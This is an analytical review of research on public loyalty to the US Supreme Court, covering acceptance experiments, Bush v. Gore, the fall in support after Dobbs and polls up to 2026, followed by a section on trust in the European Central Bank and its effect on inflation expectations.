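A weaker finding was that people with warm feelings towards the court accepted the ruling less readily than others of equal loyalty, but only if they had seen the abstract shapes. Gibson and colleagues interpret the warm feelings as an expectation of good decisions, which this ruling disappointed, and conclude that symbols stop disappointment from turning into resistance. They had predicted the opposite relationship and worked out this interpretation after seeing the data, and they say they have less confidence in it.

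### What the experiments leave open

The study assigned the pictures at random, but it could not do the same with loyalty to the court. Loyal people may differ from others in many ways, such as trusting authorities in general or disliking conflict, and any of these could make them accept a ruling. The questions about loyalty and acceptance also overlap. A standard loyalty question asks about removing justices whose decisions are consistently unpopular, and one of the acceptance questions asked about removing justices who had voted the wrong way. Some people will give the same answer to both because the questions are so similar.

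A comparison between institutions helps with the first problem. In *Why do people accept public policies they oppose?*, Gibson, Caldeira and Spence (2005) used an experiment in a representative national survey to test several reasons why people might accept a policy they dislike. Legitimacy affected acceptance, and the Supreme Court was better than Congress at turning its legitimacy into acceptance. If people did as any authority told them, the two institutions should have done equally well. Partisanship had no influence, which the three researchers counted among several puzzles in their data.

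However, people may accept the Supreme Court's decisions more readily than those of Congress because they expect a fight to be futile, rather than out of a special loyalty to the court. Someone who loses in Congress can hope for a different majority after the next election, but someone who loses on a constitutional question in the Supreme Court may have to wait decades or win an amendment, which needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states.

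Acceptance is also a weaker effect than persuasion, and the evidence that the court can persuade people who dislike a ruling is weak. In the affirmative action experiment, people who read about the ruling were more likely than others to consider the policy constitutional and to support it. But Fontana and Krewson found this change only among Democrats, who already tended to favour the policy. Republicans showed no significant change on either question. The sample was small once divided by party, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect on Republicans. Still, the result is the reverse of what Mondak's political capital hypothesis predicts, since a court that uses up its standing to win over opponents should persuade some of them. Other experiments have found persuasion on some issues where a court needs it least, because people have no strong opinion to begin with.

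### Bush v. Gore

*Bush v. Gore* is the classic example of absorption. The court decided a presidential election by a 5–4 vote, and the losing side conceded, although nearly 600 law professors protested in an advertisement in the *New York Times*.

The surveys that found no dip in the court's legitimacy are evidence about whether the ruling depleted the reservoir of support, but they are much weaker evidence about whether that reservoir made people accept the ruling. *Can the Supreme Court Generate Public Acceptance of Election Rulings?*, a study of the court's role in the 2020 election, makes this distinction. A court may keep its legitimacy through an election dispute and still be unable to make people accept its decision while the dispute is going on.

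National support is also the wrong measure for testing either claim, because the reservoir theory is about the losing side. Suppose Democrats and Republicans are equally numerous, and after the ruling loyalty falls by 12 points among Democrats and rises by 12 among Republicans. National support would not change, but the court would have lost support among the people with most reason to resist its ruling. For *Bush v. Gore* to count as a case of a reservoir that didn't drain, loyalty must have held up among Democrats.

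To show absorption, researchers would have to know how loyal individual Gore voters were to the court before December 2000, and then find that the loyal ones accepted the ruling more readily than the rest. The average for Democrats can't establish this, and neither can a survey taken only afterwards. A Democrat who tells an interviewer in 2001 that he is loyal to the court and accepts its ruling may have accepted it because he was loyal, or he may think well of the court because he has come to accept the result.

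Gore's concession complicates the case further, because many of his supporters may have followed his lead. Perhaps Gore was loyal to the court, or feared that the public would turn on him if he defied it. In that case the reservoir did protect the ruling, but through Gore's judgement rather than the separate decisions of 50 million voters. If he had refused to concede, the case would have been a much better test of the strength of the public's loyalty to the court.

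### Habit, inattention and lack of means

The reservoir of support is only one reason a disliked ruling might stand. People may also go along with it out of habit, because they haven't noticed it, or because they can do nothing about it.

Inattention must explain much of the public's acquiescence in rulings. In the symbols experiment, 68% of respondents said that they read or heard news of the Supreme Court "not very often" or less. Gibson and colleagues acknowledge that, outside an experiment, many people acquiesce in a ruling because they approve of it or don't care about the issue. Their experiment excluded both possibilities by design, so their result applies to people who know about a ruling, care about it and have lost, who may be a small part of the public in most cases. Acquiescence among the rest of the public doesn't prove that the court has a deep reservoir of support. An institution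 whose decisions affect everyone's daily life, such as a government closing schools in an epidemic, can't count on the same inattention.

Habit is harder to separate from loyalty. If people accepted rulings purely from habit, their opinion of the court would make no difference, but in the experiments it does. Yet that opinion may itself be little more than a habit. Someone who has heard since childhood that the court has the last word may express loyalty to it and accept its rulings without having thought about either. Research across countries finds that legitimacy is not always enough to produce acceptance, especially where courts are fairly young. An old court has had longer to form habits, but also longer to teach people to associate judges' robes with fairness, so habit and loyalty could each explain the difference. Either way, a new institution with good poll ratings shouldn't expect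 them to protect its decisions as well as they would protect an old court's.

Surveys are bad at measuring whether people lack the means to resist a ruling, because it takes no effort to tell an interviewer that you would support an amendment. Three-quarters of the people in the symbols experiment said they would, yet few of them would ever write to a legislator about it. Most would comply with the ruling whatever their opinion of the court. The experiments show that loyal people express less desire to resist. Researchers still have to assume that this desire would affect a real ruling, and to check that they have to study people with the power to undo one.

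### Congress and the court's decisions

If members of Congress dislike how the Supreme Court has interpreted an ordinary law, they can override the decision by passing another law. *Opportunity and Overrides*, by the political scientists Nelson and Uribe-McGuire, proposes that legislators hesitate to do this to a popular court because voters might punish them. The paper examines the 244 times that Congress passed laws nullifying Supreme Court decisions between 1973 and 2010, and measures support by the share of Americans with "hardly any" confidence in the court.

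Congress was 109% more likely to overturn a given decision when the court's public support was at its lowest than when it was at its highest. (One sentence in the researchers' account of the study reverses this relationship, but their summary and whole argument only make sense if it runs this way.) Overrides were also 256% more likely in election years. That fits the idea that legislators have voters in mind, although it could also mean that Congress rushes to finish its business before an election.

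This is better evidence of practical protection than a survey answer, because an override has real consequences, but it does not show that diffuse support provides the protection. Confidence depends heavily on satisfaction with recent performance, so a court that has just made several bad decisions will tend to score poorly. Congress might then override those decisions because they were bad, regardless of the court's standing. The period also includes at most 38 yearly levels of confidence, and anything else that changed over the same years could account for some of the difference.

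Nelson and Uribe-McGuire found no sign that ideological disagreement between Congress and the court made overrides more likely, and called the result puzzling. Uribe, Spriggs and Hansford (2014), in *The Influence of Congressional Preferences on Legislative Overrides of Supreme Court Decisions*, had set out to show that Congress overrides a decision more often the further the decision is from the views of the legislators with the deciding votes. If ideology does matter, the effect of public support may be smaller or larger than 109%, depending on whether the court tended to be unpopular in the years when Congress disagreed with it most.

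Despite these doubts, the study suggests that loyalty to a court can protect its rulings without ordinary people doing anything, as long as politicians believe that voters would defend the court. A similar belief may have protected the Bundesbank in its conflicts with German governments.

### Opinion in the years after a ruling

A ruling can also become safer because people stop objecting to it. *Backlash and Legitimation* (Ura, 2014) examined how Supreme Court decisions affected public mood, an index of how liberal or conservative Americans want government policy to be. Research on elected politicians suggests that mood moves against policy, becoming more conservative when policy becomes more liberal. Legitimation theory, which goes back to the political scientist Robert Dahl, predicts that the court's authority will instead pull opinion towards its decisions.

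Ura added up the liberal decisions that made the front page of the *New York Times*, subtracted the conservative ones, and compared the running total with mood from 1956 to 2009. He found both effects. One additional liberal decision moved mood 0.09 points in the conservative direction in the same year. Of this backlash, 28% faded in each following year. Meanwhile a movement towards the court built up at the same rate, to an eventual total of 0.09 points. After t years the remaining backlash is 0.09 × 0.72^t, and the movement towards the court is 0.09 × (1 − 0.72^t), so the net effect on mood is

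0.09 − 0.18 × 0.72^t

The effect is −0.09 in the year of the decision, −0.04 a year later, almost zero after two years and 0.02 after three. The half-life formula gives 2.1 years for the backlash. These effects are small on an index with a standard deviation of about 4.3 points, but they accumulate, and a typical year's decisions eventually moved mood by about half a point. The timing is less exact than the formula suggests, because Ura had only 54 yearly observations and his method assumes that the backlash fades and the later movement builds at the same rate.

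An older set of polls shows similar timing. Thomas Marshall had compared opinion before and after 18 decisions and found no average shift towards the court. Ura noticed that some of the follow-up polls were taken much longer after the decision than others. On Marshall's estimates, opinion first moves 7.4 points away from the court's position and then 2.2 points towards it each year, so it returns to its starting point after about 3.4 years. A poll taken within a year of a ruling would therefore capture only the backlash, and many of the studies that found no persuasion relied on such polls.

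Ura's figures for Congress count against the idea that people simply get used to a policy, whoever made it. Each important liberal law eventually moved mood 0.26 points in the conservative direction, with no later turn in the law's favour. He concludes that courts are different. But much of the variation in the mood index comes from opinions on taxes and spending. A law that expands a public programme directly satisfies some of the demand for more spending, while a ruling on free speech or police searches does not, so the contrast may partly reflect the subjects each institution deals with. Court decisions that didn't reach the front page had no significant effect on mood.

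Ura also warns against inferring individual behaviour from national totals. Mood could move towards the court because its opponents changed their minds, or because politicians and journalists gradually stopped contesting the issue. Mood also does not measure support for the court itself. But if people do come to agree with a ruling within a few years, they no longer have that reason to resent the court, and some of the support it lost could return without any appeal to democratic values.

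## How courts lose support: the abortion ruling of 2022 and after

On 24 June 2022 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* that the Constitution gives women no right to an abortion. The decision overturned *Roe v. Wade*, a popular precedent almost 50 years old, and allowed states to restrict or ban the procedure. Loyalty to the court fell soon afterwards and had not recovered by October 2023. Gibson thinks this may be the largest documented loss of legitimacy for any court. The loss followed years of argument about whether rulings could reduce a court's legitimacy at all.

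### The dispute before 2022

In 2013 the political scientists Brandon Bartels and Christopher Johnston argued that ideological disagreement with the court makes people less willing to grant it legitimacy. In *Supremely Polarizing*, Davis and Hitt (2026) describe this ideological version of the learning model as a continual check on whether the court delivers what people want. Under this model, each liberal ruling should make conservatives a little less loyal to the court and liberals a little more loyal.

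Dino Christenson and David Glick studied the 2012 ruling in which Chief Justice John Roberts, a conservative, joined the liberal justices to uphold most of President Obama's health care law. They interviewed the same people more than once, which avoids a problem with single surveys. From a single survey, researchers can't tell whether people are less loyal to the court because they think it is too liberal, or call it too liberal because they already dislike it. Gibson counts their study among the evidence that unwelcome rulings can change people's loyalty.

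Gibson and Nelson took the opposite view in 2015. They argued that loyalty depends mainly on democratic values and on goodwill that people learn early, and only slightly on party or satisfaction with rulings. In 2021 Michael Nelson and Patrick Tucker also concluded that the court's legitimacy changes little.

Both sides may have been right about the court they were studying. Suppose each ruling lowers loyalty to the court by 2 points among the losers and raises it by 2 among the winners. If liberals and conservatives alternate wins, loyalty returns to its starting point after every second ruling, and a researcher who measures it every few years will find it stable. If conservatives win ten times in a row, the two groups end up 40 points apart. Davis and Hitt make a similar argument without the numbers. They think party had little influence on diffuse support while the court's decisions favoured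 either party only sporadically, but that a lopsided majority can lower specific support enough to erode legitimacy.

The court gained such a majority in October 2020, when Amy Coney Barrett replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg and gave conservatives six of the nine seats. In *A decade-long longitudinal survey*, Jessee, Malhotra and Sen (2022) surveyed Americans three times about the policy issues before the court and compared their answers with the court's position. They found that the court had become much more conservative than the public since 2020. People had changed their beliefs about its ideology as its members and rulings changed, although many still underestimated how conservative it was.

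That is evidence for a step in Bartels and Johnston's model that critics thought most Americans paid too little attention to take. Polls provide similar evidence. According to Gallup's *New High Say Supreme Court Is Too Conservative*, no more than 33% of Americans had called the court too conservative before Barrett's appointment, but 37% did in 2021 and 42% did after *Dobbs*.

### The fall in loyalty

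Gibson tracked loyalty with his three statements about abolishing the court, removing unpopular justices and making the court less independent. In three surveys before the ruling, the first in July 2020, an average of about 30% of respondents gave no loyal answers. The average for July 2022 and February 2023 was in the low 40s, a net increase of roughly one adult in eight.

Gibson found no statistically significant difference in average loyalty between July 2022 and February 2023, but the difference between July 2020 and February 2023 was significant (p = 0.006, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about six times in a thousand). He concludes that the loss persisted.

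It did, but the February survey came too early to reveal a slow recovery. In the reservoir equation, a court that closes 15% of the gap each year regains about 9% of its loss in seven months, or 1 point here, and one that closes 30% a year regains about 2 points. A survey of 1,013 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, so Gibson could not have distinguished a court recovering at either rate from one that wasn't recovering.

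His October 2023 survey is more informative. The average number of loyal answers to the three statements reached a new low, well below its level in the earlier surveys after *Dobbs*. The survey also included three more statements, such as that the court gets too mixed up in politics. Of all respondents, 46.0% gave no loyal answer to any of the six, and only 7.2% answered all six loyally. Those 46.0% also gave no loyal answer to the original three, so the share giving none to those three had risen from about 30% before *Dobbs* to at least 46%.

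A change of polling company may explain part of this further drop. NORC ran the July 2020 survey and Verasight ran the October 2023 one, and companies recruit respondents differently. The court had also continued to decide divisive cases, including its June 2023 ruling against the use of race in university admissions, so October's low point can't be attributed to *Dobbs* alone.

### What it means for an effect to linger

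Gibson asks whether the effects of unpopular rulings linger. In the long run, most rulings affect loyalty to the court only through people's running tally of its performance. He counts an effect as lingering only if opinions of the ruling still predict loyalty among people who rate the court's performance equally.

Suppose two people are equally dissatisfied with the court, but one hated *Dobbs* and the other didn't mind it. If the one who hated it is less loyal to the court, the ruling still has an effect of its own. If they are equally loyal, the ruling's effect is already included in their general ratings of the court. Support could therefore stay low for decades after a ruling stopped having a separate effect.

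On this test, the effect had nearly disappeared by February 2023. In 2022, people who approved of the ruling were more loyal than those who disapproved, and the gap was wider among people who knew more about it. The coefficient for how much the gap widened with knowledge fell from 0.43 in 2022 to 0.15 in 2023, close to the 0.18 that Gibson had found for Barrett's appointment. In 2022, loyalty also depended heavily on whether people saw abortion as a moral question. By 2023 this made no clear difference, although opinions about abortion had hardly changed.

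Gibson concludes that a weaker direct effect survived, but the evidence is thin. The p-value was 0.043 in one of his models and 0.074 in a fuller one, on either side of the usual limit of 0.05. He suspects that most of the effect has since passed into people's general satisfaction with the court.

These results fit poorly with the theory that support returns as people forget. Opinions of *Dobbs* had lost most of their influence within seven months, yet the court's support was no higher. People seem to have kept the lower opinion of the court that *Dobbs* caused, even after the ruling became less important to them.

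### The evidence for regeneration

Values-based regeneration, the process that Mondak and Smithey proposed, implies that loyalty to the court should normally correlate strongly with democratic values. The correlation should weaken just after a shocking ruling, when people are reacting to the news, and then recover as those who believe in the rule of law come to accept the court again.

In Gibson's February 2023 data, adding three democratic values to the model raised the share of the variation in loyalty that it explained from 26% to 44%, an increase of 18 percentage points. The corresponding increase in July 2020 was 10 points. Because he asked somewhat different questions about values in the two surveys, Gibson concludes only that the connection between democratic values and loyalty was at least as strong in February 2023 as in 2020. In October 2023, when the questions closely matched those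 from 2020, the connection was about as strong as it had been then.

He knows of no survey that measured both loyalty and democratic values immediately after the ruling. Without one, he can't show that the correlation weakened, and it could only have been restored if it had. His evidence on regeneration is therefore only indirect.

The correlation could also have been high in 2023 even if no lost supporters had returned. If people with weak democratic commitments permanently stopped supporting the court while those with strong commitments continued, support would match democratic commitments more closely than before, and total support would remain low. This explanation fits Gibson's totals better than regeneration does.

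Gibson also interviewed different people each time, so his surveys cannot show whether those who withdrew their loyalty later came back. Suppose that 12 people in every 100 withdrew it in July 2022. By February, perhaps none of them had come back, or perhaps six had come back while six others had left. The totals would be identical, even though the reservoir would have regained half of its loss in the second case before new losses offset the gain. Repeated cross-sections, as such surveys are called, cannot distinguish these possibilities. A panel, which interviews the same people each time, can, but Gibson notes that panels are expensive and usually lose many members between interviews.

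### One reservoir or two

*Has the Supreme Court become just another political branch?* (Levendusky, Patterson, Margolis and colleagues, 2024) uses a panel survey of about 1,200 eligible voters in each of Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, with eight waves of interviews from the 2020 presidential campaign into 2023. It also draws on 18 national surveys, the earliest from 2005.

Surveys found little sign of a party divide over the Supreme Court before 2022. In 2022 and 2023 Democrats and Republicans clearly differed on how favourably they viewed the court, how much they trusted it, whether they thought it legitimate and whether they wanted to reform it. Democrats came to see it as less legitimate, and Republicans as more so. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *'Politicians in Robes'* (2024) reports that trust among the whole public fell from 68% in 2019 to 46% in 2022. The panel survey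 covers only three closely contested states, where campaigning is heavier than elsewhere, but the national surveys show the same division.

Gibson, by contrast, found no link between party and loyalty in his models for 2022 and 2023. The disagreement is smaller than it looks because his models compare Democrats and Republicans who hold the same opinions of the ruling and of the court. If Democrats lost their loyalty because they disliked *Dobbs*, this comparison removes the difference that Levendusky and colleagues were measuring. Davis and Hitt, who added two new national surveys to their earlier ones, report that Republicans are consistently more loyal to the court, whichever company runs the survey.

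The two teams also seem to disagree about democratic values. Levendusky and colleagues conclude that these values no longer protect the court as they once did, while Gibson finds them as strongly connected with loyalty as ever. Both could be true. Suppose that before the ruling, 80% of Democrats with strong democratic values were loyal to the court, compared with 50% of those with weak ones, and that afterwards the figures were 60% and 30%. The gap would still be 30 points, so values would predict loyalty as well as before, but loyalty would have fallen by 20 points even among the people who, according to regeneration theory, should stand by the court.

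Davis and Hitt found that people who endorse the rule of law in the abstract tend to be more loyal to the court, while people who object to particular recent cases of presidential overreach tend to be less loyal. This may help to explain such a loss of support. Someone who thinks the court is letting a president break the rules might turn against it because he values the rule of law. In that case, democratic values would rebuild support only among people who still see the court as a defender of democracy.

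So far the Democrats' loss of loyalty has not led Congress to limit the court's powers. In *Diffuse Support, Partisanship, and the Electoral Relevance of the Supreme Court*, Davis and Hitt (2024) surveyed 1,384 Americans in the week before the elections of November 2022 and asked them to rank seven issues, including health care, taxes, abortion and the court itself, by importance to their vote. Most did not treat the court as a top priority, and those with less diffuse support for it ranked it lower. In an accompanying experiment, Democrats rated a candidate who promised to reform the court only modestly stronger than one who took no position.

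Politicians therefore have little to gain from attacking the court on behalf of voters who have given up on it, so voters' indifference protects the court at least as much as their loyalty does. Levendusky and colleagues found that the court has become more important to voters, but this is consistent with indifference if its importance was low to begin with.

### An invented ruling on abortion

Gibson's experiment with a hypothetical abortion ruling gave a very different result from *Dobbs*. He questioned 1,194 people about the court before and after they heard about a ruling. About a third heard about one they were likely to welcome, and two-thirds heard about one they were likely to oppose.

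On a scale from 0 to 1, average loyalty rose by 0.01 among people who heard the welcome ruling and did not change among the others. Each person's loyalty was also very similar before and after the news, with a correlation of 0.88. The news affected satisfaction more. People who heard a welcome ruling and people who heard an unwelcome one differed by 0.17 in their satisfaction with the way the court does its job, and by the same amount in their satisfaction with its policies. Gibson saw no clear sign that bad news had a larger effect than good news.

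He offers two ways to reconcile this with the damage from *Dobbs*. One is the threshold account, in which *Dobbs* took many people past their limit. The ruling was exceptionally well publicised and came when the court had been moving consistently to the right. The other is that a ruling can change loyalty only for a short time. People had already revised their running tally after *Dobbs*, so another abortion ruling might add nothing to it, even if that ruling went much further.

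The method may also have contributed. Respondents answered the same questions twice in one interview, and some people repeat themselves to seem consistent. This can't be the whole explanation, because they also answered the satisfaction questions twice and did change those answers. A larger problem is that reading one sentence about an imaginary ruling is very different from living through a real one. Levendusky and colleagues found that the *New York Times* published more articles about the court in 2022 than in any year since 2008, and that 60% of that coverage dealt with *Dobbs* and abortion. The experiment is good evidence that bare news of a decision leaves loyalty intact, but weak evidence about a decision that dominates the news for months and that party leaders denounce every week.

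### Approval and trust up to 2026

Polls about approval, favourability or trust mostly track specific support, so they cannot extend Gibson's measure of diffuse support beyond 2023. They are still useful for showing when satisfaction changed. The table uses the approval series from Gallup (2026) and the favourability series from Pew Research Center's *Favorable views of the Supreme Court remain near historic low* (2026).

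| Question | 2020 or early 2021 | Last reading before *Dobbs* | First reading after *Dobbs* | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves of how the court does its job (Gallup) | 58% (July 2020) | 40% (September 2021) | 43% (July 2022) | 34% (September 2026) |
| Has a favourable opinion of the court (Pew Research Center) | 65% (April 2021) | 54% (January 2022) | 48% (August 2022) | 45% (July 2026) |

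Much of the decline in approval came before *Dobbs*. Approval fell to 40% in September 2021, after the court declined to block a Texas abortion law (Gallup, *Approval of U.S. Supreme Court Stalled Near Historical Low*). Approval was no lower in the month after *Dobbs*. This fits Gibson's hypothesis that satisfaction changes before loyalty, but he has too few surveys to show exactly when loyalty began to fall.

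The steady national figure for 2022 also hid a partisan split. The gap in approval between Republicans and Democrats had averaged 22 points from 2000 to 2020. Jones and Hogenboom-Jones report in *Record Party Gaps in Job Approval of Supreme Court, Congress* that it reached 61 points after *Dobbs*, a record at the time.

In July 2026 approval of the court fell to 33%, the lowest since Gallup began asking the question in 2000. This time the drop came from Republicans, whose approval fell from 79% in September 2025 to 58%, while that of Democrats was almost unchanged at 12%. During the term the court had rejected President Trump's legal basis for imposing tariffs, struck down his order limiting birthright citizenship and prevented him from immediately removing a member of the Federal Reserve Board. It had also ruled for him in other cases, for example by expanding his power to dismiss the heads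 of independent agencies.

Gallup's *Supreme Court Job Approval Slumps to Record Low* (2026) suggests that the defeats mattered more to Republicans than the victories, but this is conjecture because the timing also fits other explanations. Stohr, in *Trump's attacks fuel Supreme Court's sinking public approval*, blames the president's tirades against the court after he lost cases. Because the attacks followed the rulings, the polls cannot show whether Republicans disliked the decisions or were influenced by Trump's criticism. Some of the decline may also reflect general unhappiness with the country's largest institutions, which Axios' *Supreme Court joins Trump, Congress in job approval slump* (2026) describes.

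Other pollsters found a milder decline. In a survey by Marquette University (2026), 47% of adults approved of the court, and Republican approval had fallen from 84% in February 2025 to 74%. Pew's figure for July 2026, 45%, is 1 point above its figure for July 2023. The pollsters agree that the court is unpopular but disagree about whether it has become much more so since *Dobbs*.

Republicans have turned against the court before. Only 18% of them approved of it in 2015, after it legalised same-sex marriage nationwide and upheld a central part of Obama's health care law. From 2017, when Trump began to appoint conservative justices, their approval of the court was mostly above 60%. This gain of more than 40 points in about two years shows how fast satisfaction can return when an institution starts giving people what they want, but it is weak evidence of how fast loyalty would return if the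 institution merely stopped offending them.

Trust in the judicial branch has recovered much less. In Gallup's polls it usually exceeded 60% between 1972 and 2020, and it first fell below half in September 2022, to 47%. It was 49% in 2025 and reached a new low in September 2026, when 54% of Americans reported little or no trust (Lotz 2026, *Americans have never trusted the Supreme Court less*). The change since 2022 is too small to distinguish from sampling error, but there is no sign of a rebound. Among Democrats, the share with at least a fair amount of trust fell from 58% in 2020 to 23% in 2026.

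By a rough calculation, if trust in the court had a baseline of 60% and closed 15% of the gap to it each year, it would have risen from 47% in 2022 to about 53% in 2026. It didn't, so either trust recovers more slowly than that, or further unpopular decisions have offset the recovery. A quiet period could distinguish these explanations, but the court has had none since *Dobbs*.

### Which model fits best

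For decades researchers found loyalty to the court steady despite rulings that angered many people, but it fell by about 12 points after *Dobbs*. An ordinary ruling must therefore reduce loyalty very little, which is hard to reconcile with a reservoir that loses the same amount with every unpopular decision. Positivity theory also has trouble explaining the drop, because Americans heard far more about the court than usual in 2022 and many of them became less loyal.

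The threshold model fits the order of events. Loyalty was stable for years, approval fell in 2021, and loyalty had fallen by July 2022. The model also fits the closer link between satisfaction and loyalty after the ruling, which arose mainly because dissatisfied people had withdrawn their support. However, a single severe disappointment would have produced the same pattern as the last of many. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to compare people who disliked *Dobbs* equally and test whether those with more earlier grievances were more likely to give up on the court. They would need a panel survey that began well before 2020.

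The learning model is more convincing for the years since *Dobbs*. Many Democrats seem to have concluded that the new majority would keep ruling against them, and few decisions since then have given them reason to think otherwise. The swings in Republican approval also look like responses to the court's record. The main evidence against this model is the experiment. A ruling that legalised abortion everywhere would be a striking sign that the court was less conservative than people thought, yet the kind of ruling people heard about changed neither their loyalty to the court nor how far they placed it from their own views. Perhaps they learned nothing because they knew the ruling was invented.

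A combination of the two models therefore fits best. A threshold delayed the loss of support, and learning has kept support low since. Support could still regenerate, but this is unproven. If this reading is right, who loses matters more than how many unpopular decisions a court makes. A court can occasionally disappoint everyone without losing much support, but it risks losing the loyalty of people who come to expect that they will always lose.

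## Trust in central banks through crises

Public inattention protects a central bank less than it protects a court, because many people never hear about a court's rulings, but most notice when prices or the interest on a loan go up. Support for a central bank is also easier to follow over time. Since 1999, interviewers have asked people across the euro area, the countries that use the euro, whether they trust the European Central Bank (ECB). The record covers a financial crisis, a debt crisis, a pandemic and a surge of inflation, so it is long enough to measure a recovery in trust.

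### Why an unelected bank needs trust

A central bank's main job is usually to keep inflation close to a target, such as the ECB's 2%. When inflation is too high, the bank raises interest rates, which helps savers and hurts borrowers. Politicians who need borrowers' votes have a reason to delay rate rises, so many countries have made their central banks independent of the government. An independent bank doesn't have to win elections, but it still depends on the public in several ways, which Ehrmann reviews in *Trust in central banks*.

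Trust can help a central bank control inflation partly by shaping what people expect. If workers think prices will rise by 6%, they ask for raises to match, and firms that pay those raises put up their prices. Trust in the European Central Bank seems to keep expectations near its inflation target. In a study of Dutch consumers that Ehrmann describes, Christelis and colleagues found that more trust went with lower expectations among people who expected high inflation, and with higher expectations among people who expected very little. Trust made almost no difference among people whose expectations were already close to the target.

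*Trust in the ECB* (Dreher, 2024) reports a similar contrast in the ECB's monthly Consumer Expectations Survey. About 40% of those with no trust in the bank expected prices to rise a lot over the next three years, compared with about 20% of those with complete trust. Expectations could also affect trust, since people who expect rapid inflation have a reason to distrust the bank that is supposed to prevent it. But Ehrmann also cites a Japanese study with causal evidence that falling trust in the Bank of Japan raised inflation expectations and moved them away from the bank's target.

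Trust also protects a central bank from political pressure. Carola Binder, whose data Ehrmann summarises, studied 118 central banks in the 2010s and found that about 10% came under political pressure in an average year, nearly always to loosen policy. Strong legal independence did not reliably prevent this. In earlier work, Ehrmann and Marcel Fratzscher found that national politicians were more likely to press the ECB for looser policy when public trust in it was low, especially if their country's economy was growing slowly. Politicians seem to hold back when they think voters would side with the bank, much as members of Congress hesitate to override a popular Supreme Court.

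Finally, trust can reduce the output a country loses when it brings inflation down. Economists measure this loss by the sacrifice ratio, the percentage of a year's output lost for each percentage point by which inflation falls. If the ratio is 2, cutting inflation from 6% to 2% means losing 8% of a year's output. If greater trust lowers the ratio to 1, the loss is 4%. Ehrmann has no doubt that trust helped central banks to reduce inflation more easily in the early 2020s than in the 1970s and 1980s. However, he also attributes part of the recent surge to supply disruptions, and that inflation can fall when the disruptions end, whatever people think of the central bank.

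### Credibility and legitimacy

These benefits depend on two different beliefs. Credibility is the belief that the bank will do what it has announced, especially reach its target. Legitimacy here is the belief that it has the right to set interest rates at all. A trade unionist might be certain that the ECB will get inflation down to 2%, yet think that elected politicians should decide how many jobs to sacrifice for it. He will settle for a modest raise but cheer any politician who attacks the bank. His neighbour might accept the ECB's right to decide but expect it to fail. The neighbour will demand a large raise but defend the bank's independence. Credibility therefore steadies expectations and lets the bank lower inflation with fewer job losses, while protection from politicians depends more on legitimacy.

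Surveys seldom separate a central bank's credibility from people's acceptance of its authority. The Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular opinion survey, includes a question on whether people tend to trust the ECB. Someone who finds the bank credible but rejects its authority, or the reverse, could reasonably answer yes or no. Ehrmann, Georgarakos and Kenny came closer to measuring credibility alone by asking people how likely they thought it was, from 0% to 100%, that the ECB would maintain price stability over the next three years. In a randomised trial, they told some people the inflation target, which raised this figure only briefly and not at all among the less financially literate. When they also explained the reasons for the target, the effect was larger, lasted longer and reached the less literate too (Ehrmann describes the trial in his review). Explanation can therefore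 make a bank more credible, but the trial did not measure whether it made people readier to accept the bank's authority.

### Bursian and Faia's model

In 2018, Dirk Bursian and Ester Faia published a formal model of trust in a central bank. In the model, the bank promises low inflation, and workers and firms agree wages and prices on that basis. The bank is then tempted to break its promise, because unexpected inflation makes labour cheaper in real terms and so raises output for a while. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. People in the model are averse to betrayal, meaning they mind a loss more when it comes from a broken promise than from bad luck. They use past policy to judge whether the bank will keep its word.

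A simplified calculation, which is not part of the model itself, shows why betrayal matters. Suppose that someone who relies on the promise gains G if the bank keeps it and loses L if the bank breaks it, and that the feeling of betrayal costs him a further A. If the bank keeps its promise with probability p, relying on it is worthwhile when

pG > (1 − p)(L + A)

which means that p must be greater than

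(L + A)/(G + L + A)

Suppose a person gains G if the central bank keeps its word and loses L if it doesn't, plus a further A if he minds being betrayed. If G and L are both 1 and he doesn't mind betrayal, he will rely on the bank if it is more likely than not to keep its word. If A is also 1, the probability must be above two-thirds. People who are averse to betrayal therefore need to see a better record from the bank before they will act on what it says.

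When trust rises in Bursian and Faia's model, people become less averse to risk and spend more. Firms are less uncertain about future profits, so they produce more. Expected inflation falls, which lets the bank lower interest rates and raises demand further. Ehrmann adds that the bank's policy becomes more effective. A loss of trust has the opposite effect. Eickmeier and Petersen (2024) point out in *Toward a Holistic Approach to Central Bank Trust* that it also worsens the sacrifice ratio, which means a distrusted bank must cause a deeper slump to achieve the same fall in inflation. The deeper slump may reduce trust further. Paul De Grauwe and Yuemei Ji found a vicious circle of this kind in a different model, where a large shock that arrives when trust is low reduces trust even more, which in turn makes the shock worse.

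In Bursian and Faia's learning model, people judge the central bank by its record. The model covers only the bank's credibility, and people in it don't consider whether the bank should have its powers.

### Trust in the ECB from 1999 to 2026

Net trust in the ECB, the share of people who trust it minus the share who do not, was steady for the bank's first ten years. It fell after the financial crisis of 2008 and during the debt crisis that followed, in which several euro countries struggled to borrow. Eickmeier and Petersen report that the share of people who trusted the bank fell from a peak of over 60% to 30% in the mid-2010s. It then recovered slowly, apart from a dip in early 2022. In late 2023, 43% trusted the ECB, 42% did not, and 15% didn't know. In the latest survey, Eurobarometer (2026), 53% trusted it and 37% did not.

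| Period | Net trust in the euro area, in points | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First decade, from 1999 | 20 to 30 | Ehrmann |
| Low point, mid-2010s | About −20 | Ehrmann |
| Early 2022 | Below 0 | Dreher |
| Autumn 2023 | 1 | Dreher |
| Autumn 2025 | 11 | Eurobarometer |
| Spring 2026 | 16 | Eurobarometer |

The latest interviews took place between 12 March and 5 April 2026, after war in the Middle East had pushed up energy prices sharply, according to the European Commission's *Standard Eurobarometer 105* (2026). Trust in the ECB still rose by 3 points from the previous autumn.

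The average hides large differences between countries. In the same survey, 80% of people in Portugal trusted the ECB, as did 60% in Germany, 44% in France and Spain, and 26% in Greece. A severe crisis evidently doesn't set a country's level of trust permanently, since Portugal and Greece both needed international rescues in the debt crisis, yet Portugal now has the highest trust in the euro area and Greece the lowest.

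Research suggests that the crisis itself caused much of the fall in trust in the ECB. Ehrmann and two colleagues found that the severity of each country's banking problems explained a substantial share of its loss of trust in the ECB. Bursian and Fürth found in data for 1999 to 2010 that trust rose with economic growth and fell with unemployment, government debt and the premium governments paid to borrow. The gap between inflation and its target, which is the ECB's responsibility, made no clear difference once they accounted for these conditions. Conditions in people's own countries also mattered more than conditions in the euro area as a whole.

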